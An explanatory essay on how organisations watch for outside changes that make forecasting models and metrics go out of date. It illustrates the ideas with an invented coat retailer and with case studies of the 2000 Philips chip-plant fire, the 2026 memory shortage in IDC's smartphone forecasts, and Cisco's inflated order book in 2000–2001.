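# Environmental scanning for forecasters: how organisations watch for outside changes that make a model or metric out of date

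## How a forecast goes out of date, and what organisations watch

Environmental scanning is the gathering and use of information about events and trends outside an organisation to guide its plans. The environment includes suppliers, customers, competitors, the economy, governments and technology as well as nature. Bengston (2013), in *Horizon Scanning for Environmental Foresight*, traces the first systematic techniques to military intelligence officers following developments in enemy countries. Businesses have also long used such techniques, and public agencies have begun to. Forecasters scan because every forecasting model treats some outside conditions as fixed or changing steadily, and the forecast loses its value when those conditions stop holding.

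Take an invented British chain that sells children's winter coats. Its analyst forecasts each week's sales with one line of arithmetic:

forecast = sales in the same week last year × 1.03 × (price now ÷ price last year)^−1.5

The factor 1.03 stands for growth of 3 per cent a year. The exponent describes how parents react to price, so a 10 per cent price rise cuts the forecast by about 13 per cent. If the chain sold 2,000 coats at £60 in the second week of last November and keeps that price, the forecast for the same week this year is 2,060 coats.

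Factories, rivals and taxes appear nowhere in the formula, yet the figure of 2,060 depends on all of them:

- The two factories that sew the coats deliver twelve weeks after each order, as they did last year.
- Parents go on buying new coats at the rate of recent years, and last year's recorded sales show what they wanted to buy.
- Rival shops keep their prices roughly in step with the chain's.
- The pound holds its value against the dollar, in which the chain pays the factories, so that £60 still covers the cost.
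- The government goes on charging no value added tax (VAT) on children's clothes.

The exponent is also based on the assumption that competitors will raise their prices too. The analyst estimated it from years in which cotton costs rose for everybody and high-street shops all raised their prices together. If the chain raises its price alone, parents can buy from a competitor, and sales will fall further than the formula predicts.

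Forecasters normally assume that the way the environment is changing will continue, as Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos explain in *What can be forecast?*, a section of their forecasting textbook. For example, they may assume that a shop's coat sales will keep growing by 3 per cent. That assumption can fail slowly, as a few more parents each year turn to second-hand coats, which forecasters call drift. It can also fail suddenly and permanently, as when a discount chain opens next door, which they call a structural break. Castle and Hendry warn in *Can Economists Forecast the Future?* that sudden shifts do the most damage, and they list wars, pandemics, new policies and changed behaviour among the causes.

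### Ways of scanning

Francis Aguilar, a Harvard professor, gave environmental scanning its usual definition in 1967. As Angriawan and Abebe quote it in *Chief Executive Background Characteristics and Environmental Scanning Emphasis*, scanning means gathering information about events and relationships outside the company that would help top management in "charting the company's future course of action". The information has to bear on a decision, so a buyer at the coat chain who reads about a port strike and does nothing with the news isn't scanning.

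Aguilar described four modes of scanning from his field research, which differ in how definite the question is and how much effort goes into answering it. In undirected viewing, the buyer leafs through the trade press with no question in mind and may pick up early, ambiguous signals (planners call them weak signals). In conditioned viewing, she already has topics that worry her, such as late shipments, and notices news about them that she comes across. In informal search, she goes looking for information, for example by telephoning two of a factory's other customers after hearing that it is struggling. Formal search follows a set procedure, such as inspecting both factories' order books every quarter. A single worry can pass through all four modes. The difference matters to a forecaster because a formal search usually produces a number that can go into a formula, while a rumour rarely contains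 one.

Aguilar described what managers do. Seventeen years later, Daft and Weick (1984), in *Toward a Model of Organizations as Interpretation Systems*, tried to explain why whole organisations develop different habits. They proposed that these habits depend on whether managers believe the environment can be analysed and how actively they probe it. Choo (2001), in *Environmental scanning as information seeking and organizational learning*, kept the scheme but changed one label, from "discovering" to "searching".

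| | Managers take what comes | Managers go out and probe |
|---|---|---|
| They believe nobody can analyse the environment | Undirected viewing: hunches, rumours, chance contacts | Enacting: try something and watch what happens |
| They believe analysis will give the answer | Conditioned viewing: routine reports and records | Searching: surveys, market research, a staff of analysts |

Daft and Weick use the game of twenty questions to explain an organisation's belief about whether its environment can be analysed. Normally the players have chosen a word that good questions will find. In a variant that the physicist John Wheeler described, nobody has chosen a word and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones, so the questions themselves produce the result. A company that surveys demand for a known product is playing the ordinary game, and one that launches a product nobody has asked for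 is closer to Wheeler's. Experience also shapes the belief. Aguilar had studied a company whose managers forecast sales accurately from statistics, because sales followed demand for petroleum, which in turn followed population, car sales and petrol consumption. At a similar company in another industry, the statistics bore no relation to sales, so managers relied on judgement.

Two English clothing companies show that industry alone does not determine how a company scans. Managers at one routinely recorded economic conditions, past sales and weather forecasts, and used these records to predict sales and schedule production. Managers at the other talked to a few store buyers, salesmen and contacts in rival firms, and dropped in on a few shops to see what seemed to be selling. Daft and Weick class the first company as a conditioned viewer and the second as an undirected one. The coat chain,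 with its formula and sales history, is also a conditioned viewer.

Each habit has a drawback. Choo observes that undirected viewing takes almost no resources but leaves a firm open to surprise. He illustrates the risk of conditioned viewing with Clayton Christensen's study of the disk drive industry, where manufacturers listened closely to their largest customers and so overlooked new technologies that those customers rejected but new kinds of customer wanted. Searching guards against this, but it takes money and staff. When Motorola built an intelligence system in the 1980s, it hired a professional intelligence officer, Jan Herring, to design it. A central office kept the database and led company-wide analysis, the divisions collected their own material, and a committee of senior executives set the priorities. The company also paid for Japanese technical literature and language training.

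Forecasters tend to overlook that enacting can provide evidence missing from their records. The coat chain has never been the only one to raise prices, so it cannot learn from its records how parents would react. It can find out by raising the price in three shops for a month.

Daft and Weick offered their scheme as tentative hypotheses. Choo found it consistent with earlier research but still wanted field tests of its specific predictions. The scheme is more useful for describing how firms scan than for choosing how a firm should scan.

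The research agrees that managers watch customers, competitors and suppliers, which specialists call the task environment, far more than the general environment of politics, technology and social change. Angriawan and Abebe describe how this habit can reinforce itself, because executives interpret news through what they already know, and the news they pick out then strengthens the same picture. In their study of 90 American computer and food manufacturers, chief executives with longer careers in the industry and experience of more business functions generally put more emphasis on scanning. For most firms, using a checklist is more practical than choosing a chief executive on that basis.

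### Two checklists

The best known is PESTEL, which stands for political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal factors. The Business Development Bank of Canada's *PESTEL analysis* credits Aguilar with the whole model, while *The impact of political, economic, socio-cultural, environmental and other external influences*, a page on the British public health site HealthKnowledge, credits him with four headings (economic, technical, political and social, or ETPS). Other people rearranged and extended these over the years, according to HealthKnowledge. For the coat chain, the six headings might bring up a trade dispute with the country where the factories stand, a weaker pound, a fashion for second-hand clothes, online sizing tools, a run of mild Novembers, and a tax on children's clothing. A buyer focused on suppliers would perhaps have thought of only two of these without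 the list.

The economist Michael Porter (2008) offers a checklist for a single industry in *The Five Competitive Forces That Shape Strategy*. He argues that profits depend on five forces: rivalry among existing competitors, the bargaining power of suppliers, the bargaining power of customers, the threat of new entrants and the threat of substitutes. Substitutes are easy to miss because they often look nothing like the product. Porter includes buying a used item or doing without, and for a seller of coats that children outgrow in a year, used coats are serious competition. He advises analysts to work out how a particular government policy changes each of the five forces, rather than treating government as a sixth. A licensing rule, for example, can keep entrants out.

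Porter's method explains average profitability over a full business cycle, usually three to five years. He sets aside the weather and the business cycle as short-run influences, but an analyst forecasting coat sales for the second week of November needs to account for them. Porter also recommends using numbers where possible, such as the product's share of the buyer's costs and what it would cost the buyer to switch, and warns against lists of qualitative factors.

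Neither checklist connects an item to a model. BDC says that PESTEL identifies forces and does not supply strategies. More elaborate systems often have the same gap. Bengston reproduces a standard form, from the futures researchers Theodore Gordon and Jerome Glenn, for recording each item a scanner finds. It has spaces for the category, a leading indicator, the source, comments, significance, current status, the people or bodies involved, and the scanner's name with the date. It has no space for the forecast the item affects, or for the value at which somebody must act. A scanner at the coat chain could therefore complete the form for second-hand clothing without anyone updating the analyst's forecast of 2,060.

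### Linking the list to the model

An organisation can watch for outside changes by starting from its model's assumptions, which is also the idea behind assumption-based planning. For each assumption, it picks an indicator, a quantity that would move if the assumption failed. It then sets a trigger, the value at which a stated review or action must begin, and names one person to watch the indicator.

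| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories deliver twelve weeks after an order | Weeks from order to arrival, every shipment | Fourteen weeks, twice running | Buyer | Cap the forecast at the stock due to arrive; give part of the next order to a third factory |
| Parents buy new coats at the rate of recent years | Children's coats on two second-hand sites, counted monthly | 50 per cent more than a year earlier | Marketing manager | Survey 200 shoppers; rebuild the model if one in five bought used |
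| Rivals' prices move with the chain's | Price of a similar coat at three rivals, every Monday | Average more than 10 per cent below the chain's for two weeks | Pricing manager | Lower the forecast by judgement for six weeks, then review |
| The pound is strong enough to hold the price at £60 | Pound against the dollar | 6 per cent below the rate in the supply contract | Finance manager | Rerun the forecast at £66, which gives about 1,790 coats |
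| Children's coats stay free of VAT | Budget statements and Treasury consultations | A published proposal to tax them | Finance manager | Prepare a scenario at £72 |
| Recorded sales show what parents wanted | Share of sizes out of stock at closing time on Saturday | More than 5 per cent | Shops manager | Estimate the lost sales and correct the records |

The triggers need the most thought. Rivals often run weekend discounts, so a trigger that a single Monday of low prices could set off would produce many false alarms. Waiting for two weeks of low prices filters out most of them but delays the warning by a week. A review is worth its cost when the chance that the assumption has failed is greater than the cost of the review divided by the loss it would prevent. If a review takes £500 of an analyst's time and would save £20,000 in unsold coats, a chance above 2.5 per cent justifies it. Rebuilding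 the model or changing factories costs far more, so most of the responses begin with a cheaper step. In the second-hand row, for instance, the marketing manager surveys 200 shoppers before anyone changes the formula.

Lead time, the gap between deciding to act and the action taking effect, limits what any trigger can achieve. Coats for the second week of November have to be on order by mid-August. If an indicator moves in July, the chain can still change the size of the order, but by October it can change only prices, staffing and the date of the sale. The chain should judge an indicator's value by what it can still change when the indicator moves.

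The table has no row for the weather, although a mild November would hurt sales badly, because no indicator available in August predicts November temperatures well enough to justify changing an order. The chain can protect itself in other ways, for example by paying a little more to a factory that will sew a second batch at short notice.

Bengston notes that full-time scanning teams risk becoming isolated from decision-makers, so each row of the table has an owner who already has the authority to carry out the response, or at least to start it.

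### When to revise, and how far

Three things can prompt a revision. One is a trigger in the table, and another is the calendar, when the analyst re-estimates the model every January whether or not anything seems wrong. Scheduled revision takes little effort, is easy to audit and is good at catching drift, but if a rival opens in February, the schedule won't prompt a revision until the following January.

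The remaining prompt is the model's own errors. Forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, so 1,648 coats sold against a forecast of 2,060 is an error of −412. Errors reveal breaks whose cause nobody thought to list, and a computer can monitor them automatically, often using a running statistic called a tracking signal. But errors come late, because nobody can properly evaluate a model until the data for the forecast period have arrived, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos explain in *The basic steps in a forecasting task*, another section of their textbook, which OTexts publishes online. By the time the coat chain sees its first bad error in November, the coats are already in the warehouse. Errors can also mislead by cancelling out. If a rival closes in the same month that parents start buying second-hand, the forecast may look excellent even though two of its assumptions have failed.

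Outside signals are useful because they can arrive before the sales data. But they need interpretation, and some will be false alarms. A forecaster who relies on only one of the three prompts will miss changes that another would have revealed.

How much to revise the forecast is a separate decision. Suppose a discount chain opens beside every shop at the start of November and takes a fifth of the shops' sales. Last year the shops made 2,000, 2,200 and 2,400 sales in the second, third and fourth weeks of the month. This year the model forecasts 2,060, 2,266 and 2,472 for those weeks, but the shops make 1,648, 1,813 and 1,978. The forecasts are too high by 412, 453 and 494, and the error grows with the season.

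The quickest repair is an overlay, an adjustment made by judgement to the model's output without changing the model. For example, an analyst might multiply each forecast by 0.8 until Christmas. Overlays suit changes whose size people can judge before there are data to measure it. Each overlay needs an end date and a written reason, or it may stay in use for years after people have forgotten why it was added.

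Re-estimation keeps the formula but recalculates its numbers from newer data. It works well for drift, but after a structural break it can produce a number that fits no period. At the end of January the analyst has thirteen weeks of data from after the rival arrived, when sales were 0.82 times the previous year's, and thirty-nine weeks from before, when they were 1.03 times. The average is about 0.98, far too high for a chain that has just lost a fifth of its trade. Using only the recent weeks gives 0.82, which is right until the following November. From then on, last year's sales already include the loss, and the formula subtracts it again.

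A rebuild changes the formula itself, here perhaps by adding the rival's price. It takes the longest and needs enough data from the new conditions to estimate the new term. A simpler rebuild can serve in the meantime. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, develop forecasting devices that avoid systematic failure after a lasting shift. One of the main ideas is differencing, which means modelling changes instead of levels. The coat chain could take last week's actual sales and apply last year's week-to-week change. For the third week of November that gives 1,648 × 2,200 ÷ 2,000, or 1,813, which is what the chain sold. The method misses the first week and then recovers, because last week's sales already include the loss. It works even if nobody knows that a rival has opened. However, its forecasts are noisier. If snow closes the shops for three days, the following week's forecast will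 be too low.

### When the metric fails

A metric, a measure that people use to judge performance or the state of the world, can go out of date in the same way. The coat chain treats recorded sales as a metric of demand. Suppose that parents want 2,600 coats in the second week of November, but the chain has followed its forecast and stocked only 2,060. It sells all 2,060, so the forecast error is zero and the forecast looks perfect, although 540 customers left without a coat. Next year's forecast then starts from 2,060 instead of 2,600. Revising the model will not help, because the fault lies in the sales data it uses and in the error measure used to judge it. The last row of the table therefore covers empty shelves.

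A metric can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure without anyone making a mistake. If parents begin trying coats on in the shops and ordering them from the chain's website, sales per shop will fall while the business grows, and a manager who closes the weakest shops on that evidence will lose website orders too. According to Daft and Weick, organisations keep using such measures because managers once had good reason to think the data important and the organisation became conditioned to them, so the reports keep arriving and people keep reading them. A metric therefore needs a row in the table, just as a model assumption does, with an indicator from another source. For sales per shop, the chain could ask website customers at the checkout whether they had tried the coat on in a shop first.

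## Suppliers: a chip factory fire in 2000 and the memory shortage of 2026

The coat chain's first assumption was that its factories would deliver on time. In early 2000 Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden, two of the world's largest mobile phone makers, were assuming the same about a chip factory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, run by the Dutch company Philips. Together they took 40 per cent of its output, according to a business school case study by Walker and Wilson. Both were about to launch phones that needed those chips.

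Lightning struck the plant on 17 March and started a fire that lasted about ten minutes. According to Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones*, a page of company history, staff put it out before the fire brigade arrived, and the plant's managers promised that production would recover within a few days. But smoke and soot damage stopped production for months. Grey and Shi, in *Enterprise Risk Management A Value Chain Perspective*, say the plant was shut for only a few weeks, which may mean that some lines restarted well before output was back to normal.

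Nokia's planners noticed a gap in the flow of chips within days, before they had heard about the fire, and began checking the missing parts every day instead of every week. Grey and Shi recount that the problem got senior executives' attention at once. Without waiting to see whether the promise of a few days would hold, Nokia's engineers began redesigning a circuit board to make the phones less dependent on Philips, while its managers went to the Philips head office in Amsterdam to demand extra resources. Nokia also moved orders to other Philips plants and to Japanese and American chip makers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Risk to Avoid Supply-Chain Breakdown*. Nokia kept its production forecast by giving up the assumption about Albuquerque early. Walker and Wilson credit it with losing no phone production.

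Ericsson heard about the fire too. But the junior technician who took the message didn't tell his supervisors until early April, so for about two weeks the company went on planning as if the chips would come. It had no other supplier for them. Ericsson then scaled up its own production of the chips in Sweden, in what it said was record time, but still ended up about 7 million phones short.

Both companies had received the same weak signal, news of a small fire that was already out, with a reassuring estimate from the supplier. By itself, that hardly justified rewriting a production plan. But somebody at Nokia was already tracking missing deliveries. Nokia also had a crisis plan ready, so it could act on bad news immediately. At Ericsson, a technician had to judge alone whether a ten-minute fire in another country was worth reporting to a manager.

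It is less clear how much the second sources mattered. MIT Sloan Management Review contrasts Nokia's several suppliers with Ericsson's single one, but Grey and Shi describe the plant as the sole source of critical chips for both companies, which would make speed the deciding factor. Nokia's hurried redesign suggests that some Philips parts had no ready substitute and that Nokia had to create one. It had time because it started in March. By April it had probably also taken spare capacity that Ericsson would have wanted.

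### What the fire cost Ericsson

Ericsson's president, Kurt Hellström, recalled in RCR Wireless' *Ericsson infrastructure growth on track, handset sales fall short of goal* that the company had 11 to 12 per cent of the world handset market at the start of 2000 and was aiming for 15 per cent. Ericsson had also forecast a profit on phones, but by late July it no longer expected to achieve either. The phone division's results come from CNNMoney (2000) for the first half of the year, from Ericsson's *Interim Report* (2000) for the first nine months, and from the company history for the full year.

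| Period in 2000 | Phone division's result | Explanation Ericsson gave |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Small profit | |
| April to June | Loss of SEK 2.29 billion | Fire at Philips; buyers moving to cheaper phones |
| January to September | Loss of SEK 5.9 billion | Component shortages, with price competition and restructuring still to come |
| Full year | Loss of SEK 24 billion | Restructuring made up half |

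CNNMoney's *Ericsson affirms forecast* (2000) quotes an interview in which Hellström admitted that the lost volume wouldn't return in the third quarter either. Phone revenue had still grown by 29 per cent in the quarter of the first loss, so a manager who watched only sales would have seen nothing wrong.

The figures don't support the popular claim that the fire caused the whole collapse of Ericsson's phone business. MIT Sloan Management Review puts the lost sales at $400 million, or about SEK 3.6 billion at that summer's exchange rate, against a loss of SEK 24 billion for the year. The damage estimates are also inconsistent, because seven million missing phones and $400 million of missing sales imply less than $60 a phone, which is too low for an average handset in 2000. In October, Ericsson's board was asking for longer battery life, built-in aerials and better design, none of which was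 related to the fire.

### Time-to-recover and time-to-survive

David Simchi-Levi, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a method in March 2012 for finding such weak points before anything goes wrong. Simchi-Levi and colleagues, in *Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain*, describe how the car maker Ford applied it. They treat each supplier site, factory and warehouse as a node in a network and attach two numbers to it, which MIT News defines in plain terms:

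- Time-to-recover is how long the node will take to return to full function after a disruption.
- Time-to-survive is the longest period for which the supply chain can go on matching supply with demand while the node is down.

Recovery can happen at another site. The trade publication SCDigest explains that if a second shift at another plant could replace the lost volume in three weeks, the time-to-recover is three weeks, even if the damaged building needs a year of repairs. A firm is exposed wherever its time-to-survive is shorter than its time-to-recover, because its stock and alternatives will run out before supply is restored.

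For a network as large as Ford's, analysts use a computer model that removes one node at a time and reallocates the remaining stock and capacity as well as it can. The results show how long the network can keep up with demand and how much output it loses by the time the node recovers. The analysts don't need to know whether the cause was a fire, a flood or a bankruptcy, or how likely any of these was. Simchi-Levi and colleagues put off the question of probability until the company knows what a stoppage would cost. They explain in the published version of their paper, *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, that managers tend to ignore unlikely events, however serious, and to distrust precise estimates of their probability.

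Suppose that one of the coat chain's factories sews 1,000 coats a week and buys its cloth, zips and padding from one supplier each. For a single part, the arithmetic is short:

time-to-survive = stock ÷ (weekly use − weekly supply from elsewhere)

coats lost = (time-to-recover − time-to-survive) × (weekly use − weekly supply from elsewhere)

The second line applies only when the time-to-recover is the longer of the two.

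| Supplier | Stock, in coats' worth | Supply from elsewhere, per week | Time-to-survive | Time-to-recover | Coats lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth mill | 6,000 | 0 | 6 weeks | 5 weeks | 0 |
| Zip maker | 2,000 | 500 | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 3,000 |
| Padding maker | 12,000 | 0 | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 0 |

Cloth is the most expensive material, but the factory has six weeks of it, and a sister mill could take over the weaving in five. The factory is more exposed to losing its zip maker, although each zip costs only 60p. If it makes £10 on each coat, that loss would cost it £30,000. Buying another 3,000 zips for £1,800 would raise the time-to-survive to ten weeks and close the gap.

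The factory needs a probability only at this point, and a rough guess is enough. If storage and interest on the extra zips cost £360 a year, they are worth having when the yearly chance of a stoppage is above 360 ÷ 30,000, or 1.2 per cent. By contrast, the factory holds nine weeks more padding than it needs and could run that stock down. Ford similarly found that some of its supplier sites had a time-to-survive of many months, sometimes almost a year. Simchi-Levi saw a chance to cut inventories there and share the savings, SCDigest reported.

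The time-to-recover figures are the least reliable in the table, because they usually come from the suppliers. If the zip maker promised to be back in three weeks, the factory would look safe, but such promises can be wrong, as Philips's promise to be back in days was. The time-to-survive comes largely from the factory's own records, so it is the better number to act on when nobody knows how long a stoppage will last. The buyer can then ask whether the zip maker can prove that it will be back within four weeks. If another zip maker needs three weeks' notice, she has one week to decide, and a silence as long as the one at Ericsson would last two.

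Time-to-survive also works as an indicator, since it shrinks whenever stock runs down or an alternative supplier closes. The natural trigger is when time-to-survive falls below time-to-recover. Ford told Simchi-Levi that it used the method to monitor changes in exposure daily or weekly, according to The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain*. Toyota set out to cut time-to-recover to two weeks throughout its supply chain.

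Ericsson had built something similar on its own after the fire. By 2003 its risk managers were estimating how long it would take to recover the supply of a part and the value of the business that a stoppage would interrupt. Norrman and Wieland (2020), in *The development of supply chain risk management over time*, found that this vigilance slowly faded between 2002 and 2007, as few incidents occurred and key people retired. It returned with better tools, including a system called Sites@Risk, which from 2008 could map every plant and supplier site near an incident within minutes. Having this map meant that Ericsson could check its suppliers with little effort when an earthquake hit Osaka on the morning of 18 June 2018. By the time Norrman and Wieland arrived at headquarters for their interviews, staff had identified the suppliers in the area, contacted them and concluded that no action was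 necessary.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Ericsson's chip supply came under pressure again in 2026, as builders of data centres for artificial intelligence bought up components. In July, Ericsson reported rising costs but limited financial impact, which it credited to its resilient supply chain (Mukherjee, *Ericsson second-quarter profit tops expectations, warns on AI costs*). Phone makers fared much worse, and forecasts from the market researcher IDC (International Data Corporation), which counts phone shipments every quarter, show how quickly the outlook changed.

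Phones need two kinds of memory chip, DRAM for what the phone is working on and NAND for files and apps. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the DRAM. In late 2025 they were moving production towards memory for AI servers, especially high-bandwidth memory, which is more profitable. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) describes the shift as a zero-sum game, because each silicon wafer used for an AI processor's memory can't be used for a mid-range phone or a laptop.

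In the 2026 memory shortage, the suppliers were working normally but had found better-paying customers. There was no damaged factory to repair, so recovery required new factories. A phone maker looking for another supplier had to compete with every other phone maker for the same chips.

| Date of IDC forecast | Shipments in 2026, against 2025 | Average phone price in 2026 | When IDC expected relief |
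|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | +1.2% | | |
| 2 December 2025 | −0.9% | $465 | No date |
| 26 February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | Mid-2027 |
| 26 May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 | 2028 |
| 26 August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | 2028 |
| 2 December 2026 | −14.0% | About $585 | Second half of 2028 |

The memory shortage was only one reason for the first cut. Popal, Reith and Scarsella (2025), in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025*, also cited Apple's decision to move its next basic iPhone from autumn 2026 to early 2027, which they expected to reduce iPhone shipments by 4.2 per cent. Sixteen days later, IDC reported that the shortage had worsened since it prepared those figures. It kept its official forecast because the situation was still changing, but also published two scenarios, with falls of 2.9 and 5.2 per cent.

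The scenarios were a sensible way to express uncertainty, but their range was much too narrow. Ten weeks later, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) forecast a fall more than twice as deep as the one in the worse scenario. IDC acknowledged the miss in *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026). The price assumption was the most clearly wrong, since the pessimistic scenario had the average phone price rising by 6 to 8 per cent and IDC now expects a rise of 28.7 per cent for 2026.

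The next two cuts were smaller. In May IDC took account of the war between the United States and Iran, which had raised oil and transport prices (IDC, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026*, 2026). In August *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) lowered the forecast again, and IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) puts the expected fall for the second half of the year alone at 27.2 per cent. Four cuts in a row suggest that IDC was responding to news too slowly, since a forecast that reflects all available information should be as likely to rise as to fall at the next revision.

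The last column of the table gives the date when supply was expected to recover, the assumption that Ericsson got wrong in 2000. Between the forecasts of February and December 2026, that date moved back by at least a year. The forecast for 2027 also fell, from growth of about 2 per cent to a decline of 12.6 per cent, which would leave 953 million phones, the lowest total since 2012. IDC now estimates that supply agreements and firm AI orders take up about half of all DRAM and NAND capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026, Android Authority).

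### How early the supplier signals came

Two kinds of signal from suppliers moved the forecast: the price of memory, which rose sharply from the autumn of 2025, and allocation, meaning how much memory chip makers would let each customer have. Phone makers faced tighter allocation than at any point in the past decade, according to ICTbusiness' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026*. IDC cites both signals only in general terms and doesn't name a contract price or allocation notice that prompted a revision, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

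Prices are easier to turn into a forecast. IDC estimated in December 2025 that memory made up 15 to 20 per cent of the cost of a mid-range phone's components. By August 2026 memory cost nearly four times as much as a year earlier. If other costs stayed the same, that would raise the phone's component bill by 45 to 60 per cent. The analyst then has to judge how much of the increase the maker will pass on and how many buyers will keep their old phones, and IDC's scenarios went wrong at this step.

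Signs of the shortage appeared about six months before the sales data showed it. The shortage began accelerating in mid-October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *IDC warns PC market could shrink up to 9% in 2026*. Worldwide smartphone shipments first fell in the first quarter of 2026, by 4.1 per cent, ending ten quarters of growth. *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* (Popal, Scarsella and colleagues, 2026) reported that figure on 14 April. IDC had first cut its forecast nineteen weeks earlier, and it made the large cut in February, nearly seven weeks before the April figure. The full effect of the shortage did not appear until the third quarter, when shipments fell by 22 per cent, the steepest quarterly fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

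Forecasters who waited for forecast errors to reveal the memory shortage would at first have adjusted in the wrong direction. In late 2025 phone makers hurried to ship before memory became more expensive, and IDC expected the fourth quarter to beat its earlier projections. An analyst would normally respond to a positive forecast error like this by raising the next forecast. More detailed figures were less misleading. *China Smartphone Market Declined 0.8% in 4Q25* (Wong and Guo, 2026) reported in January that most Chinese brands had already reduced shipments of their cheapest models because of memory costs.

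Early warning of the shortage helped only the companies that could still act on it. Apple and Samsung had the cash and long-term agreements to secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead, which gave them a far longer time-to-survive than their rivals. They also sell more expensive phones, in which memory is a smaller share of the cost. In the second quarter of 2026, Apple's shipments rose by 14.9 per cent and Samsung's by 8.1 per cent, while those of Xiaomi, which depends more on cheap phones, fell by 26.4 per cent. But even 24 months of supply secured in December 2025 would run out in December 2027, and IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028, so Apple and Samsung will have to renew their agreements during the shortage.

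In December, IDC raised its forecast of 2026 phone shipments to 1.09 billion, a fall of 14.0 per cent, and cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million. Part of the change may be timing, because IDC had noticed in October that some makers were raising production despite slow sales, expecting components to be even scarcer in 2027. Shipments count phones that leave the maker, whether or not anyone has bought them. Consumer purchases during China's Singles' Day sales in November were 22 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some of the phones in the 2026 total may therefore be sitting in warehouses. Orders are an even less reliable guide to demand in a shortage, because customers who fear going without ask for more than they need.

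## Customers: Cisco's order book in 2000 and 2001

Cisco Systems, a Californian company, makes routers and switches, which direct traffic through the internet and company networks. In 2000 it could follow its customers' orders more closely than almost any other manufacturer. *E-Business Innovation at Cisco* (Anderson, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2003) reports that customers placed nearly 90 per cent of their orders on Cisco's website and that executives could see worldwide sales up to the minute. Accountants could close the books within a day. Partner factories built most of the products, and Cisco's system notified them as soon as an order came in.

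Planners projected sales from bookings (new orders), backlog (orders not yet delivered) and past sales, which had grown by an average of 75 per cent a year through the 1990s. Because orders come before sales, bookings looked like an early indicator of demand, and Cisco could check them daily. The method also had a good record. Until 2001 Cisco had met or beaten Wall Street's estimates for years, according to InternetNews' *Cisco Warning Sobers Street*. John Chambers, the chief executive, assured investors that the company's systems could forecast demand with near-scientific precision, according to Dataquest's *Cisco's Comeback*.

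The forecasts depended on the assumption that each order came from a customer who would take the goods and pay for them, and Cisco could not test this assumption by counting the orders more often.

### From 26-week waits to a 30 per cent fall

Cisco forecast that orders would drop in late 1999 while customers prepared for the millennium bug, a flaw in the way older software stored dates. Demand grew instead, and some customers had to wait months, former vice president Mike Moone recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths*. Cisco responded by stockpiling components that were slow to obtain and signing longer-term contracts for others. By late 2000 it was telling customers that delivery would take 26 weeks, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001).

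| Quarter ending | Sales | Events |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | $5.7 billion | Demand was beating Cisco's forecasts |
| October 2000 | $6.5 billion | Cisco went on adding stock and capacity |
| January 2001 | $6.75 billion | The carriers Sprint and WorldCom cut spending in December; Cisco's orders fell in January |
| April 2001 | $4.73 billion | Cisco cut jobs and wrote off stock |
| July 2001 | $4.3 billion | |
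| October 2001 | $4.4 billion | |

Chambers said that growth fell from 70 per cent to below zero in January. He kept projecting revenue growth of 50 per cent until 6 February, when he lowered the figure to 30 per cent. In March Cisco announced its first job cuts and warned that the slowdown could last more than two quarters. On 16 April Cisco (2001) said that sales would be about 30 per cent lower than in the previous quarter and that it would cut 8,500 jobs, 2,500 of them temporary and contract posts. Sales for the quarter were only 4 per cent below those of a year earlier.

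Reports put Cisco's charge for unwanted stock at $2.5 billion, $2.25 billion or $2.2 billion. The first figure was an estimate that Cisco announced on 16 April, before the quarter had ended. The other two are roundings of the $2.249 billion it actually booked. In the next quarter Cisco took back $187 million, mainly because getting out of contracts with suppliers cost less than expected. CNNMoney's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001) reported the $187 million as a further charge, but Cisco (2001) lists it as a benefit in its annual report, which brings the charge for the year down to $2.062 billion.

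Even the charge Cisco booked depended on a forecast. Cisco's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended April 28, 2001* (2001), a quarterly report to the American stock market regulator, sets out the company's rule of writing off stock beyond what it expected to sell of each product in the next twelve months. A lower sales forecast would therefore have produced a larger charge. By the end of July, Cisco had scrapped $105 million of the written-off stock, sold $89 million and found a use for another $49 million.

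### Ordering twice

A customer who needs a router soon and hears that it will take six months can order the same router from two or three distributors, keep the first to arrive and cancel the others. He loses nothing if cancelling is free. Each distributor passes the order on to the manufacturer, which books two or three sales where there will be one. Bookings therefore overstate demand most when supply is tightest, which is also when a manufacturer most wants to know how much to expand. The coat chain's sales records had the opposite error, because they left out customers who found the shelves empty.

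Ian Bell, a former Cisco manager, told the Los Angeles Times that some customers had double- and triple-ordered to get products on time. He left in 1999, before the worst of the duplicate ordering, but Cisco's quarterly report for April 2001 also lists the risk that customers might place the same orders through several of its sales channels if it couldn't shorten its delivery times.

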